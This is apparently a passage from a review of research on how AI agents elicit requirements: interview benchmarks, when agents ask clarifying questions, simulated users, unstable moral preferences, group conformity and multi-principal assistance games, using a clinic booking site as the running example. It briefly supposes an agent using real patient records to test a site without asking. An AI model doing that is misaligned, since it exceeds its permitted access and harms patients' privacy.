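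Jin and colleagues report that reasoning made every model's questioning more efficient. Their measure gives a new detail found at turn *i* a credit that shrinks as the interview goes on:

efficiency = the sum of 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1) over all turns that found a new detail ÷ the highest total possible in that number of turns

An interviewer that asks one good question and stops gets a perfect score of 1. Reasoning shortened the interviews of five of the seven models, so part of the apparent gain may come from stopping sooner. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. GPT-5.2's direct interviews should contain about 2,000 turns, but the breakdown by type of question lists only 437.

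Newer models have replaced all seven, so the scores describe early 2026. They also depended heavily on the instructions.

### A map of subjects to ask about

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, gave GPT-5.1 several kinds of guidance and tested it on the same 101 websites. They included both prompts by Korn and colleagues, a method based on the mistakes that Shen and colleagues collected, and a new system called OntoAgent:

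| Guidance | All details found | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Long prompt from Korn and colleagues | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| Short prompt from Korn and colleagues | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Mistakes to avoid, from Shen and colleagues | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Three sentences of better instructions tripled the share of details found. The models could therefore do better than their low scores in the first test.

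OntoAgent gives the model a tree of subjects. Human experts chose the top level, which contains interaction, content and style. Below these are functions, such as login and search, and below each function are details, such as how to sort the search results. Each detail comes with a possible question. Before any interview, a language model builds the lower levels from five descriptions of each type of website. It adds a new function only when no existing one fits, which keeps the tree from growing too large.

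During an interview, OntoAgent works as follows:

1. It scores the branches by their relevance to the client's first request and starts with the most relevant.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining details in the current branch again, using what the client has said since.
3. It has the language model turn the highest-ranked detail into a question that fits the conversation.
4. If the client rejects a function, it drops all the details below it. After several fruitless questions about one top-level subject, it asks whether the client wants anything else there, and drops the subject if the answer is no.

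The tree alone raised the share of details found from 13% to 41%. Scoring the branches raised it to 58%, ranking them again before each question raised it to 64%, and removing rejected branches raised it to 69%. Six other models found between 55% and 68% with the same system. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, found 63%, compared with 8% under plain instructions. A good list thus made up for most of the difference between models, much as structured questions made up for students' inexperience in Agarwal and Tanniru's experiment.

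OntoAgent also had an advantage that a real project might not offer. Its three top-level subjects are the same three categories the benchmark uses to sort missing details, and the descriptions used to build its tree came from a separate part of the collection that supplied the test websites. This favored questions about style, which accounts for most of OntoAgent's lead over the list of mistakes, while it found slightly less than the list did on content.

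A tree for the clinic would have to come from descriptions of medical booking systems, and even a good tree could lead to mistakes. If the manager said that patients would not need to log in, the system would drop every question about logging in, including whether referring doctors need accounts. The benchmark can't reveal such a mistake because its client wants only what is on a fixed list. The benchmark's requests also state all the main functions of each site. The scores therefore measure how well a model fills in details, and are weak evidence of whether it would discover who the clinic's site is for.

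### Whether agents ask at all

The models in these tests were assigned to ask questions, whereas an agent with a task to complete must first detect that something is missing.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a shared directory or producing a report from an access log. They made the goal, the context or the constraints of each task either ambiguous or missing. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each worked in four harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and control what it sees. An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task and broke none of the original constraints, including any that the request no longer mentioned:

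| Problem with the request | Runs with a question | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
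| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took each run with a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the complete request. The estimated gain is therefore:

gain = share of runs with a question × average improvement in those runs

When the goal was missing, each question brought an improvement of 75.5 percentage points, which multiplied by the asking rate of 0.318 gives an estimated gain of about 24 points. When a constraint was missing, the improvement per question was 65 points, but agents asked so rarely that the estimated gain was only 3. The estimates assume that one answer would supply everything the request lacked.

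Agents asked least when a constraint was missing, probably because they could keep working without it, whereas a missing goal leaves an agent unsure what to produce. Suppose the clinic manager forgets to say that the agent must not open real patient records. The agent could use them to test the site and finish the job without ever having a reason to ask. An agent that asks only when it is stuck will miss this important kind of question, so it should ask what it may access before it starts.

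How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. On average across the six kinds of incomplete request, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Across models, the rate ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low rate in one product therefore doesn't show that the underlying model rarely asks.

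Explicit permission to ask does not guarantee good use of the answers. Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, present SpecBench, which has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users. An agent reads a summary of a user's past conversations, asks up to five or ten questions, and then predicts which options the user would choose in 80 design decisions. The table shows the results with a limit of ten questions:

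| Agent | Model | Questions asked | Stopped early | Cases in which questions improved the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 1% | 80% |
| Cursor CLI | GPT-5.4-mini | 9.9 | 3% | 78% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 | 17% | 61% |
| Buddy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 0% | 92% |

Wang and colleagues describe Gemini CLI as an overconfident developer who works alone. But it asked more than nine questions on average, so its weaker result probably has more to do with what it asked or how it used the answers. Claude Code and Cursor CLI, by contrast, often used up their questions when drafting a specification, although the later ones added little.

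Buddy, the researchers' own agent, asked fewer questions in the drafting task. It puts each design choice to three simulated users. One is given the real user's full profile, one is given most of it and one is given none of it. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it without asking the real user. Its specifications averaged 4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for Claude Code, so it mainly saved the user's time. However, three simulated clinic managers might all agree that a booking site is for patients, and Buddy would then skip the most important question, which is who the site is for.

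An agent can ask too little or too much, so a score for asking has to penalise both. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, uses tasks whose gaps appear only as the agent works. It combines precision *P*, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the clinic's request has four gaps. An agent that asks five questions and addresses two of the gaps has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.44. An agent that asks 40 questions to cover all four has a precision of 0.1 and scores 0.18. Agents failed on the benchmark in three ways. Some held a wrong belief and noticed no gap, some recognised that they were uncertain but made the mistake anyway, and others asked broad questions that did not address the gap.

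### What training rewards

Wang and colleagues suspect that agents such as Gemini CLI stop asking early because their developers optimise them to complete tasks efficiently. This is plausible. Suppose a developer trains the clinic's agent with an automatic test that checks only whether patients can book an appointment. A site designed for the wrong patients would still pass, so asking whom the site is for adds nothing to the agent's score. If asking also uses up limited time, or if nobody in the training environment can answer, an agent that guesses will score higher than one that asks. Training would then discourage a question that is worth 27 to the manager after the deduction for asking.

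In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with simulated users. One version used GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. This raised the model's score on a travel-planning test from 26.7% to 42.3%, but its accuracy on a test of whether to ask or proceed barely changed, from 65.7% to 66.1%. Rewarding results therefore didn't teach the model when to ask, though this doesn't show that the training made it ask less.

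Ordinary outcome training has trouble assigning credit to a question. If an agent asks something and then succeeds, the training reinforces the question even if the agent would have succeeded without it. CLEAT, the researchers' own method, measures the difference directly:

1. It pauses a conversation and picks a question the agent could ask.
2. From that point, it runs some attempts in which the agent asks the question and others in which the agent continues as it likes. The user's hidden goal is the same in all of them.
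3. It subtracts the average result without the instruction to ask from the average result with it.
4. It uses these differences to train a small controller that predicts which questions are worth asking, and uses the attempts to train the agent itself. It then repeats the process, because the value of a question changes as the agent improves.

This measure differs from the value of information, which assumes that the agent makes the best use of an answer. Suppose the clinic's agent always hears the truth, but still builds for new patients in three of every ten cases where the manager says "existing patients". After subtracting 5 for asking, it averages 85.4, compared with 95 if it made the best use of the answers. Suppose also that, without being told to ask, it would ask half the time and average 76.7. Telling it to ask is then worth only 8.7, and would be worth more if the agent used answers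 better.

CLEAT raised accuracy on the ask-or-proceed test to 84.0% and the travel score to 63.7%. It had the highest average in all ten of the paper's main comparisons. But on requests with missing information, the trained model resolved every required point in only 35% of cases. 48% of its final answers were correct, so it must have reached some of them without clarifying everything.

HiL-Bench also rewarded good questions directly, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in domains outside its training. Together with CLEAT, this suggests that much of the reluctance to ask comes from training and that developers can change it.

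### How lifelike simulated users are

Many of these results depend on how closely a simulated user resembles a person. The ReqElicitGym team checked this by replaying 33 recorded interviews with people. At each of 555 turns, they gave the interviewer's words to the simulated client and compared its reply with the person's. They measured how often both revealed a requirement or both withheld one, using Cohen's kappa:

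κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The simulated client scored a kappa of 0.73, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that score substantial. The simulated client revealed something the person had withheld in 8% of the relevant cases, and withheld something the person had revealed in 13%.

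Two features of this check make the agreement less impressive. The simulated client received a label marking each question as relevant or irrelevant to a requirement, which a person would have had to work out. The recorded interviews also appear to be those Korn and colleagues collected, since both sets contain 15 about the salon and 18 about the ski resorts. If so, the human clients were mostly students who had just read a description of what they were supposed to want. The check then shows that a simulated client can resemble someone playing a role, which is easier than resembling a real client such as a clinic manager.

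A simulated user like this is too easy to interview in some ways. Like the simulated grocery shoppers described earlier, it starts with a written account of its goals. It does not tire after 15 questions, fear for its job or accept a suggestion out of politeness. An interviewer could score well with it while asking leading questions that would distort a real person's answers.

In other ways, the benchmark is too hard. The ReqElicitGym client never volunteers anything, whereas the clinic manager revealed the problem with cancellations by complaining about Monday mornings. The benchmark therefore puts open questions at a disadvantage.

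Simulated users may still be good enough to show which interviewer is better. In a small test of OntoAgent, six students played the salon or ski-resort owner and rated four interviewers for effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. The order was the same as with the simulated client:

| Interviewer | Details found with the simulated client | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|
| OntoAgent | 69% | 5.87 |
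| Mistakes to avoid | 52% | 5.11 |
| Short prompt | 39% | 4.58 |
| Long prompt | 38% | 4.47 |

This evidence is encouraging but weak. Only six people took part, they were again playing roles, and the researchers report their ratings of the interviews, not how many requirements each interviewer found.

Language models may also be easier than people for other language models to predict, and the other tests have not ruled this out. In SpecBench, a model chose the simulated users' preferences, and Buddy used additional simulated users to guess them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users differ fundamentally from real ones. CLEAT depends on simulation even for training, because it needs the same person to continue from the same moment several times, both with and without having heard the question, and a real clinic manager can't forget a question and start again.

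A more realistic test would recruit people who want software for their own work and have no written list of requirements. An agent would interview them and build the software, and they would judge it after using it for a few weeks. This would take far longer than running 101 simulated interviews, but it could reveal needs that nobody had thought to put in the answer key.

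## Asking about moral values, and asking several people

An answer key works only if people already have answers. The clinic manager probably knows who the site is for, but may never have thought about whether a cancelled appointment should go to the patient who has waited longest or to the one with the worst symptoms. The manager may form a view only because the agent asked.

### Preferences that depend on the question

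Psychological research since about 1970 suggests that many preferences form only when someone asks about them. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* quotes a comparison of three views. In the first, people read off a preference as they would their temperature, with some error. In the second, they know it as they know the multiplication table. In the third, they construct it as they answer. The clinic examples have mostly used the first two, in which the manager answers correctly either with a fixed probability or always. If the third view is right, there may be no θ to discover until the agent asks, and the form of the question helps to determine it.

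The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played 53 complete games with their own money. The players first chose between bets in pairs. One bet offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a small chance of a large win, but both had the same average value, as in this pair:

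| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 in 12) | 9 chips |
| Large win | 79 chips (2 in 12) | 5 chips (10 in 12) | 9 chips |

Later, the players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for, under rules that made an honest price the best strategy. Across the ten kinds of favourable pair, they had chosen the likely win 229 times out of 484. In 185 of those cases (81%), they then put a higher price on the large win. When they had chosen the large win, they put a higher price on the likely win only 10% of the time.

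Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. The predicted reversal also occurred in 76% of cases with bets that lose money on average, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that players inflated their prices to bargain or to keep playing. Inflated prices would have made reversals less likely in those bets. According to Slovic, economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it. It disappeared only in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

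The paired bets were equally good on average, so a small influence from how the question was asked could reverse which one people preferred. A manager is much less likely to reverse a clear preference, such as which patients the site is for. In moral questions, the options are more often close. The manager might choose "worst symptoms" over "longest wait" but then give the longer wait more points when asked to score each policy out of 100. Neither answer is obviously the mistake, so the agent should show the manager both.

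### The same dilemma on different days

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question more than once. Members of the public read about two fictional patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, making 60 decisions in each. In the larger of two studies, six of the dilemmas appeared twice in every session, in varying layouts so that people would not recognise them.

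Of the 52 people in the analysis, only five were perfectly consistent. The group almost never changed their minds about the three easy cases, but in the three hard ones they departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. By comparison, someone who answered by tossing a coin all 20 times would depart from their more frequent answer about 41% of the time.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one case), so carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when the two patients scored nearly equal under the weights implied by their other answers.

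Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than models of different people, which agreed 73% of the time. About half of the apparent inconsistency within a person comes from the method, because 60 answers are too few to learn a rule exactly. Even models trained on a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89% of the time.

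The samples were small, and the participants had nothing at stake. Even so, the results expose a difficulty for any agent that chooses which questions to ask. Hard cases reveal the most about how someone weighs competing considerations, but a single answer is also least reliable in those cases.

Close calls also show a limit of the value of information. If the manager sees two policies as nearly equal, a better answer would hardly improve the result as the manager scores it, so the agent has no reason to ask again. But the choice still matters to the patient who loses the appointment. Unless the agent counts the effects on patients separately, it will treat the hardest moral questions as the least important.

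### When choosing the questions helps

Active value elicitation means learning what a person values by choosing questions to ask them, rather than waiting for evidence. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works better than asking random questions. It compares random pairs of cases with two ways of choosing the next pair based on the answers so far: picking the pair with the highest information gain, or picking the pair about which the current model is least certain. Each setting had 50 simulated people, who each answered up to 50 questions.

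Both methods learned faster than random questions while three assumptions held. The simulations then broke each one:

| Assumption | How the simulated person broke it | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | Changed how they weighed the features after 10, 20 or 30 answers | With five features, information gain often recovered and moved ahead. With ten features and a late change, both methods were often no better or worse |
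| The model can represent the person's reasoning | Used if-then rules, combinations of features, or facts that the model lacked | Better when the mismatch was small, about equal when it was large |
| Answers contain little noise | Made random errors in comparing two cases | Information gain stayed ahead |
| | Had weights that varied from one question to the next | Almost no advantage |

A change of mind does particular harm because the method uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Suppose the manager begins by weighing symptoms, waiting time, age and distance from the clinic, and after 30 questions decides that only symptoms should count. The agent has used those questions to measure weights that no longer apply, and it will use the same weights to choose the next few questions, whereas random questions would not depend on the old answers.

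These simulations can't show how often real people break the assumptions, but two later studies help with that. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney decisions for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. For instance, someone might count a patient's drinking only above a certain amount. Breaking the second assumption therefore seems to be common.

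*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on stability with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated dilemmas 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied most than for the 147 most consistent people. A language model trained on everyone's answers together reduced the difference to 5 points, but predicted every group less accurately.

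Participants who were more consistent relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An agent should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that reflect what matters to people, but the choices look the same in both cases. The researchers conclude that learning from choices alone has a fundamental limit and that future methods should also collect people's reasons.

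### How asking can help people decide

If people partly construct their preferences while answering, asking both measures those preferences and prompts people to think. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted to know more about the patients. A survey that recorded one choice per person would have missed both the changes and the uncertainty. The physician who discovered his main objective when Ferrari pointed out a contradiction had a similar experience.

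An agent that silently infers the manager's values from past bookings gives the manager no chance to correct its inferences. It would learn, for example, that the clinic has always favoured patients who phone at eight in the morning, and might build that preference into the site. If the agent asked about this first, the manager might well say that the clinic never intended it.

A changed view is not always a better one, since a questioner can also lead someone to an answer. The kidney studies do not measure whether people's later views were wiser. The agent can at least check whether the manager still holds a view after some reflection. It could ask for a choice and a reason, put the same dilemma differently a few days later, and describe a patient who would lose out. If the manager still holds the view, the agent has better reason to rely on it than it would after a single answer. If the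 answers conflict, the agent should show the manager the conflict instead of averaging them.

This takes far more of the manager's time than one question, so it makes sense only for a few decisions with serious consequences for other people.

### Turning a value into a rule

Even a considered view has to become something that software can follow. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, show how requirements engineers do this for a network of body sensors that monitors patients and detects emergencies. Their method replaces a value with something observable that stands for it, which they call a proxy, and then with a rule:

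| Step | In the sensor system |
|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Consent |
| Goal | Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised |
| Formal rule | If consent is "full" and the patient has not authorised a sensor, do not monitor with that sensor |

A program translates the goals and tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, do that", with exceptions and deadlines. A checking tool then searches for situations in which two rules conflict. It found one, which occurs when a patient switches to partial tracking. One rule forbids the system from continuing to track the patient outdoors, while another requires outdoor tracking to continue once it has started.

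Without the tool, a programmer might have settled this conflict without telling anyone. Instead, two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to discuss it. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymize the data, change how the system transmits it, and remove the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

The rules no longer conflict, but a patient who refuses outdoor tracking may now be tracked anonymously instead. The patient didn't want to be tracked at all, and the solution protects only their identity. No patient took part in the meeting. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that the method can find conflicts, but not that the resulting rules express what patients value.

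The translation also loses something at earlier steps. Consent is a poor proxy for autonomy if a patient agrees only because the alternative is no monitoring. The formal rule is also narrower than the goal it expresses, since it applies only when consent is "full". Other rules cover partial tracking, so the gap may be harmless. But a tool that only compares rules with one another cannot detect when a rule doesn't match the intention behind it.

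The clinic's agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might turn "be fair to patients" into "offer each cancelled appointment to whoever has waited longest, and hold it for them for ten minutes". Anyone can check whether the site follows this rule, but the rule would regularly pass over patients who can't look at their phones at work. The agent should keep the original value beside the rule and ask people affected by the rule to try it on particular cases.

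### Groups that appear to agree

When people are asked for requirements as a group, they may all accept a requirement that they privately oppose, because each believes that the others want it. *The Role of the Abilene Paradox in Group Requirements Elicitation Processes* (Appan, Mellarkod and Browne, 2005) studied this in a requirements workshop. The paradox is named after a story about four people who drove 106 miles through a dust storm for a bad meal in Abilene, Texas, although none of them had wanted to go.

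The researchers first asked 64 students which features they would want on a shopping website. A week later, each student joined a session with an analyst and four other participants, who were secretly working for the researchers. The group discussed four features on which that student had expressed a strong opinion. For the first two, all four accomplices took the opposite view, and the student spoke last. For the other two, one accomplice took the student's side.

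Some students had heard that anyone who disagreed with the group would have to write a page explaining why. Others had heard that the group would award them up to five points of course credit. A third set received no special instructions. Appan and colleagues conclude that people will agree with a group even when it contradicts their own earlier opinions, and that real workplaces probably exert more pressure than a laboratory.

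The experiment shows pressure to conform more clearly than it shows the paradox, in which everyone is privately opposed. It also counted any difference from the first survey as a sign of that pressure, but some students may have changed their minds in the intervening week, as people did about kidneys, or been convinced by the accomplices' arguments. Even students without special instructions faced four people who disagreed with them, so the design can't separate these explanations.

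The researchers recommend anonymous online sessions, or assigning someone to argue against the group. They returned to the problem in a later journal article, *Investigating illusions of agreement in group requirements determination* (2018). An agent can easily follow the first recommendation by questioning the receptionists, doctors and patients separately before they meet, then telling the meeting what people disagree about without naming anyone. But at a clinic with two receptionists, leaving out the names may not hide who said what.

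### Viewpoints and negotiation

Private answers will often conflict. Requirements engineers handle this with viewpoint methods, in which the analyst writes a separate description of the system for each group and then compares them. Keeping the descriptions separate prevents the analyst from obscuring a contradiction too early. For the clinic, booking might require a deposit from patients in the manager's description but be free in the patients' description.

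The stakeholders then negotiate to find something both sides can accept. In Barry Boehm's WinWin method, each stakeholder lists the conditions under which they would consider the project a success. When two conditions clash, the group records an issue, proposes options and writes down what it agrees on. Asking why each side wants something often helps. The manager may want deposits only to reduce missed appointments, and reminders with an easy way to cancel might do that without charging anyone.

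Some stakeholders will not give their real reasons. Price and Cybulski (2005), in *Consensus Making in Requirements Negotiation*, observe that stakeholders' goals often conflict directly and that individuals often put private objectives well above those of management. A written agreement may also hide reservations. *Group Decision Support for Requirements Negotiation* (2012) describes student teams of six to eight who chose which requirements to implement, and treats their decisions as an agreement with the course instructors. Given the experiment with accomplices, an agent should be slower to conclude that a group's decisions show agreement.

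### Assistance games with several people

The standard assistance game rewards honesty because the person and the agent share one goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives each person a separate reward that the agent does not know at first. The agent tries to maximize some measure of the group's welfare, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and someone may gain by misleading the agent.

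The researchers apply the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. They call a method straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Suppose people care mainly about what the agent does later, and hardly at all about the direct results of their own demonstrations. Then a method that involves no chance is straightforward only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Under any other such method, the best thing to tell the agent can depend on what other people tell it.

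In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study an agent that infers a single reward from everyone's pooled demonstrations. A person can mislead the agent to pull the result towards their own wishes, usually by acting as if they like or dislike something more than they do. The researchers show that a computer can quickly calculate the best exaggeration, but only when given what the others have demonstrated.

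People have less reason to exaggerate when it costs them something. In the second paper, each person maximizes:

β × the person's own reward from the demonstration + the person's reward from what the agent then does

β is the weight given to the demonstration's direct results. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M* and β is greater than *M*, nobody can gain by misleading the agent. Smaller values also help; for example, in a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly falls from one third when β is 0 to one ninth when β is 1.

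An interview answer has a β close to zero, because saying something takes almost no effort. When interests conflict, asking is therefore one of the easiest methods to manipulate. The agent could supplement interviews with a trial. If the receptionists say that calls make other work impossible, the clinic could let them send calls to an answering machine for a week, on condition that they ring everyone back. Receptionists who had exaggerated would gain little and take on extra work.

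Developers face the same problem when they train one model on many people's ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, and defines a weaker version that allows a small gain. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that current agents are designed for a single user and have no built-in way to distinguish users' roles, keep one user's information from another or resolve conflicts between users.

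### A conflict that no question removes

Suppose the clinic's patients want to be able to telephone a person, and the receptionists want fewer calls. The agent has asked both groups for their reasons and found no design that satisfies everyone. It knows what each remaining design is worth to each group:

| Design | Patients | Receptionists | Sum | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone number on every page | 100 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
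| Number appears after an attempt to book online | 55 | 55 | 110 | 55 |
| No telephone number | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |

The two groups still want conflicting things, but the agent already knows every figure in the table. Another question about what either group wants would therefore add no value, and the agent would lose 5 to the deduction for asking.

The choice now depends on how the agent combines the figures. If it maximizes the sum, the two extreme designs tie and the compromise comes last. Giving one group more weight breaks the tie but never favours the compromise. If patients have weight *w* and receptionists 1 − *w*, the extreme designs score 20 + 80*w* and 100 − 80*w*. At least one of these scores is always 60 or more, while the compromise scores 55. If the agent protects the worse-off group, it picks the compromise. Both rules assume that 100 means the same to a patient as to a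 receptionist, which no interview can establish.

Either rule gives people a reason to misreport if the agent has to ask for the figures. Under the sum, the receptionists can break the tie by claiming a telephone number on every page is worth 0 to them instead of 20. Under the other rule, they can claim that design is worth 0 and the compromise is worth 10. If the patients answer honestly, the worse-off group then appears to get 0, 10 and 20 from the three designs, so the agent removes the telephone number. The receptionists get 100 instead of 55, and the patients get 20.

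The agent can still ask who has the authority to decide, and show that person the table. It should record the manager's reply as a decision, not as a fact about the patients. Somebody should also speak for the patients before the manager decides, because the manager works beside the receptionists every day and seldom hears from patients who gave up trying to book.
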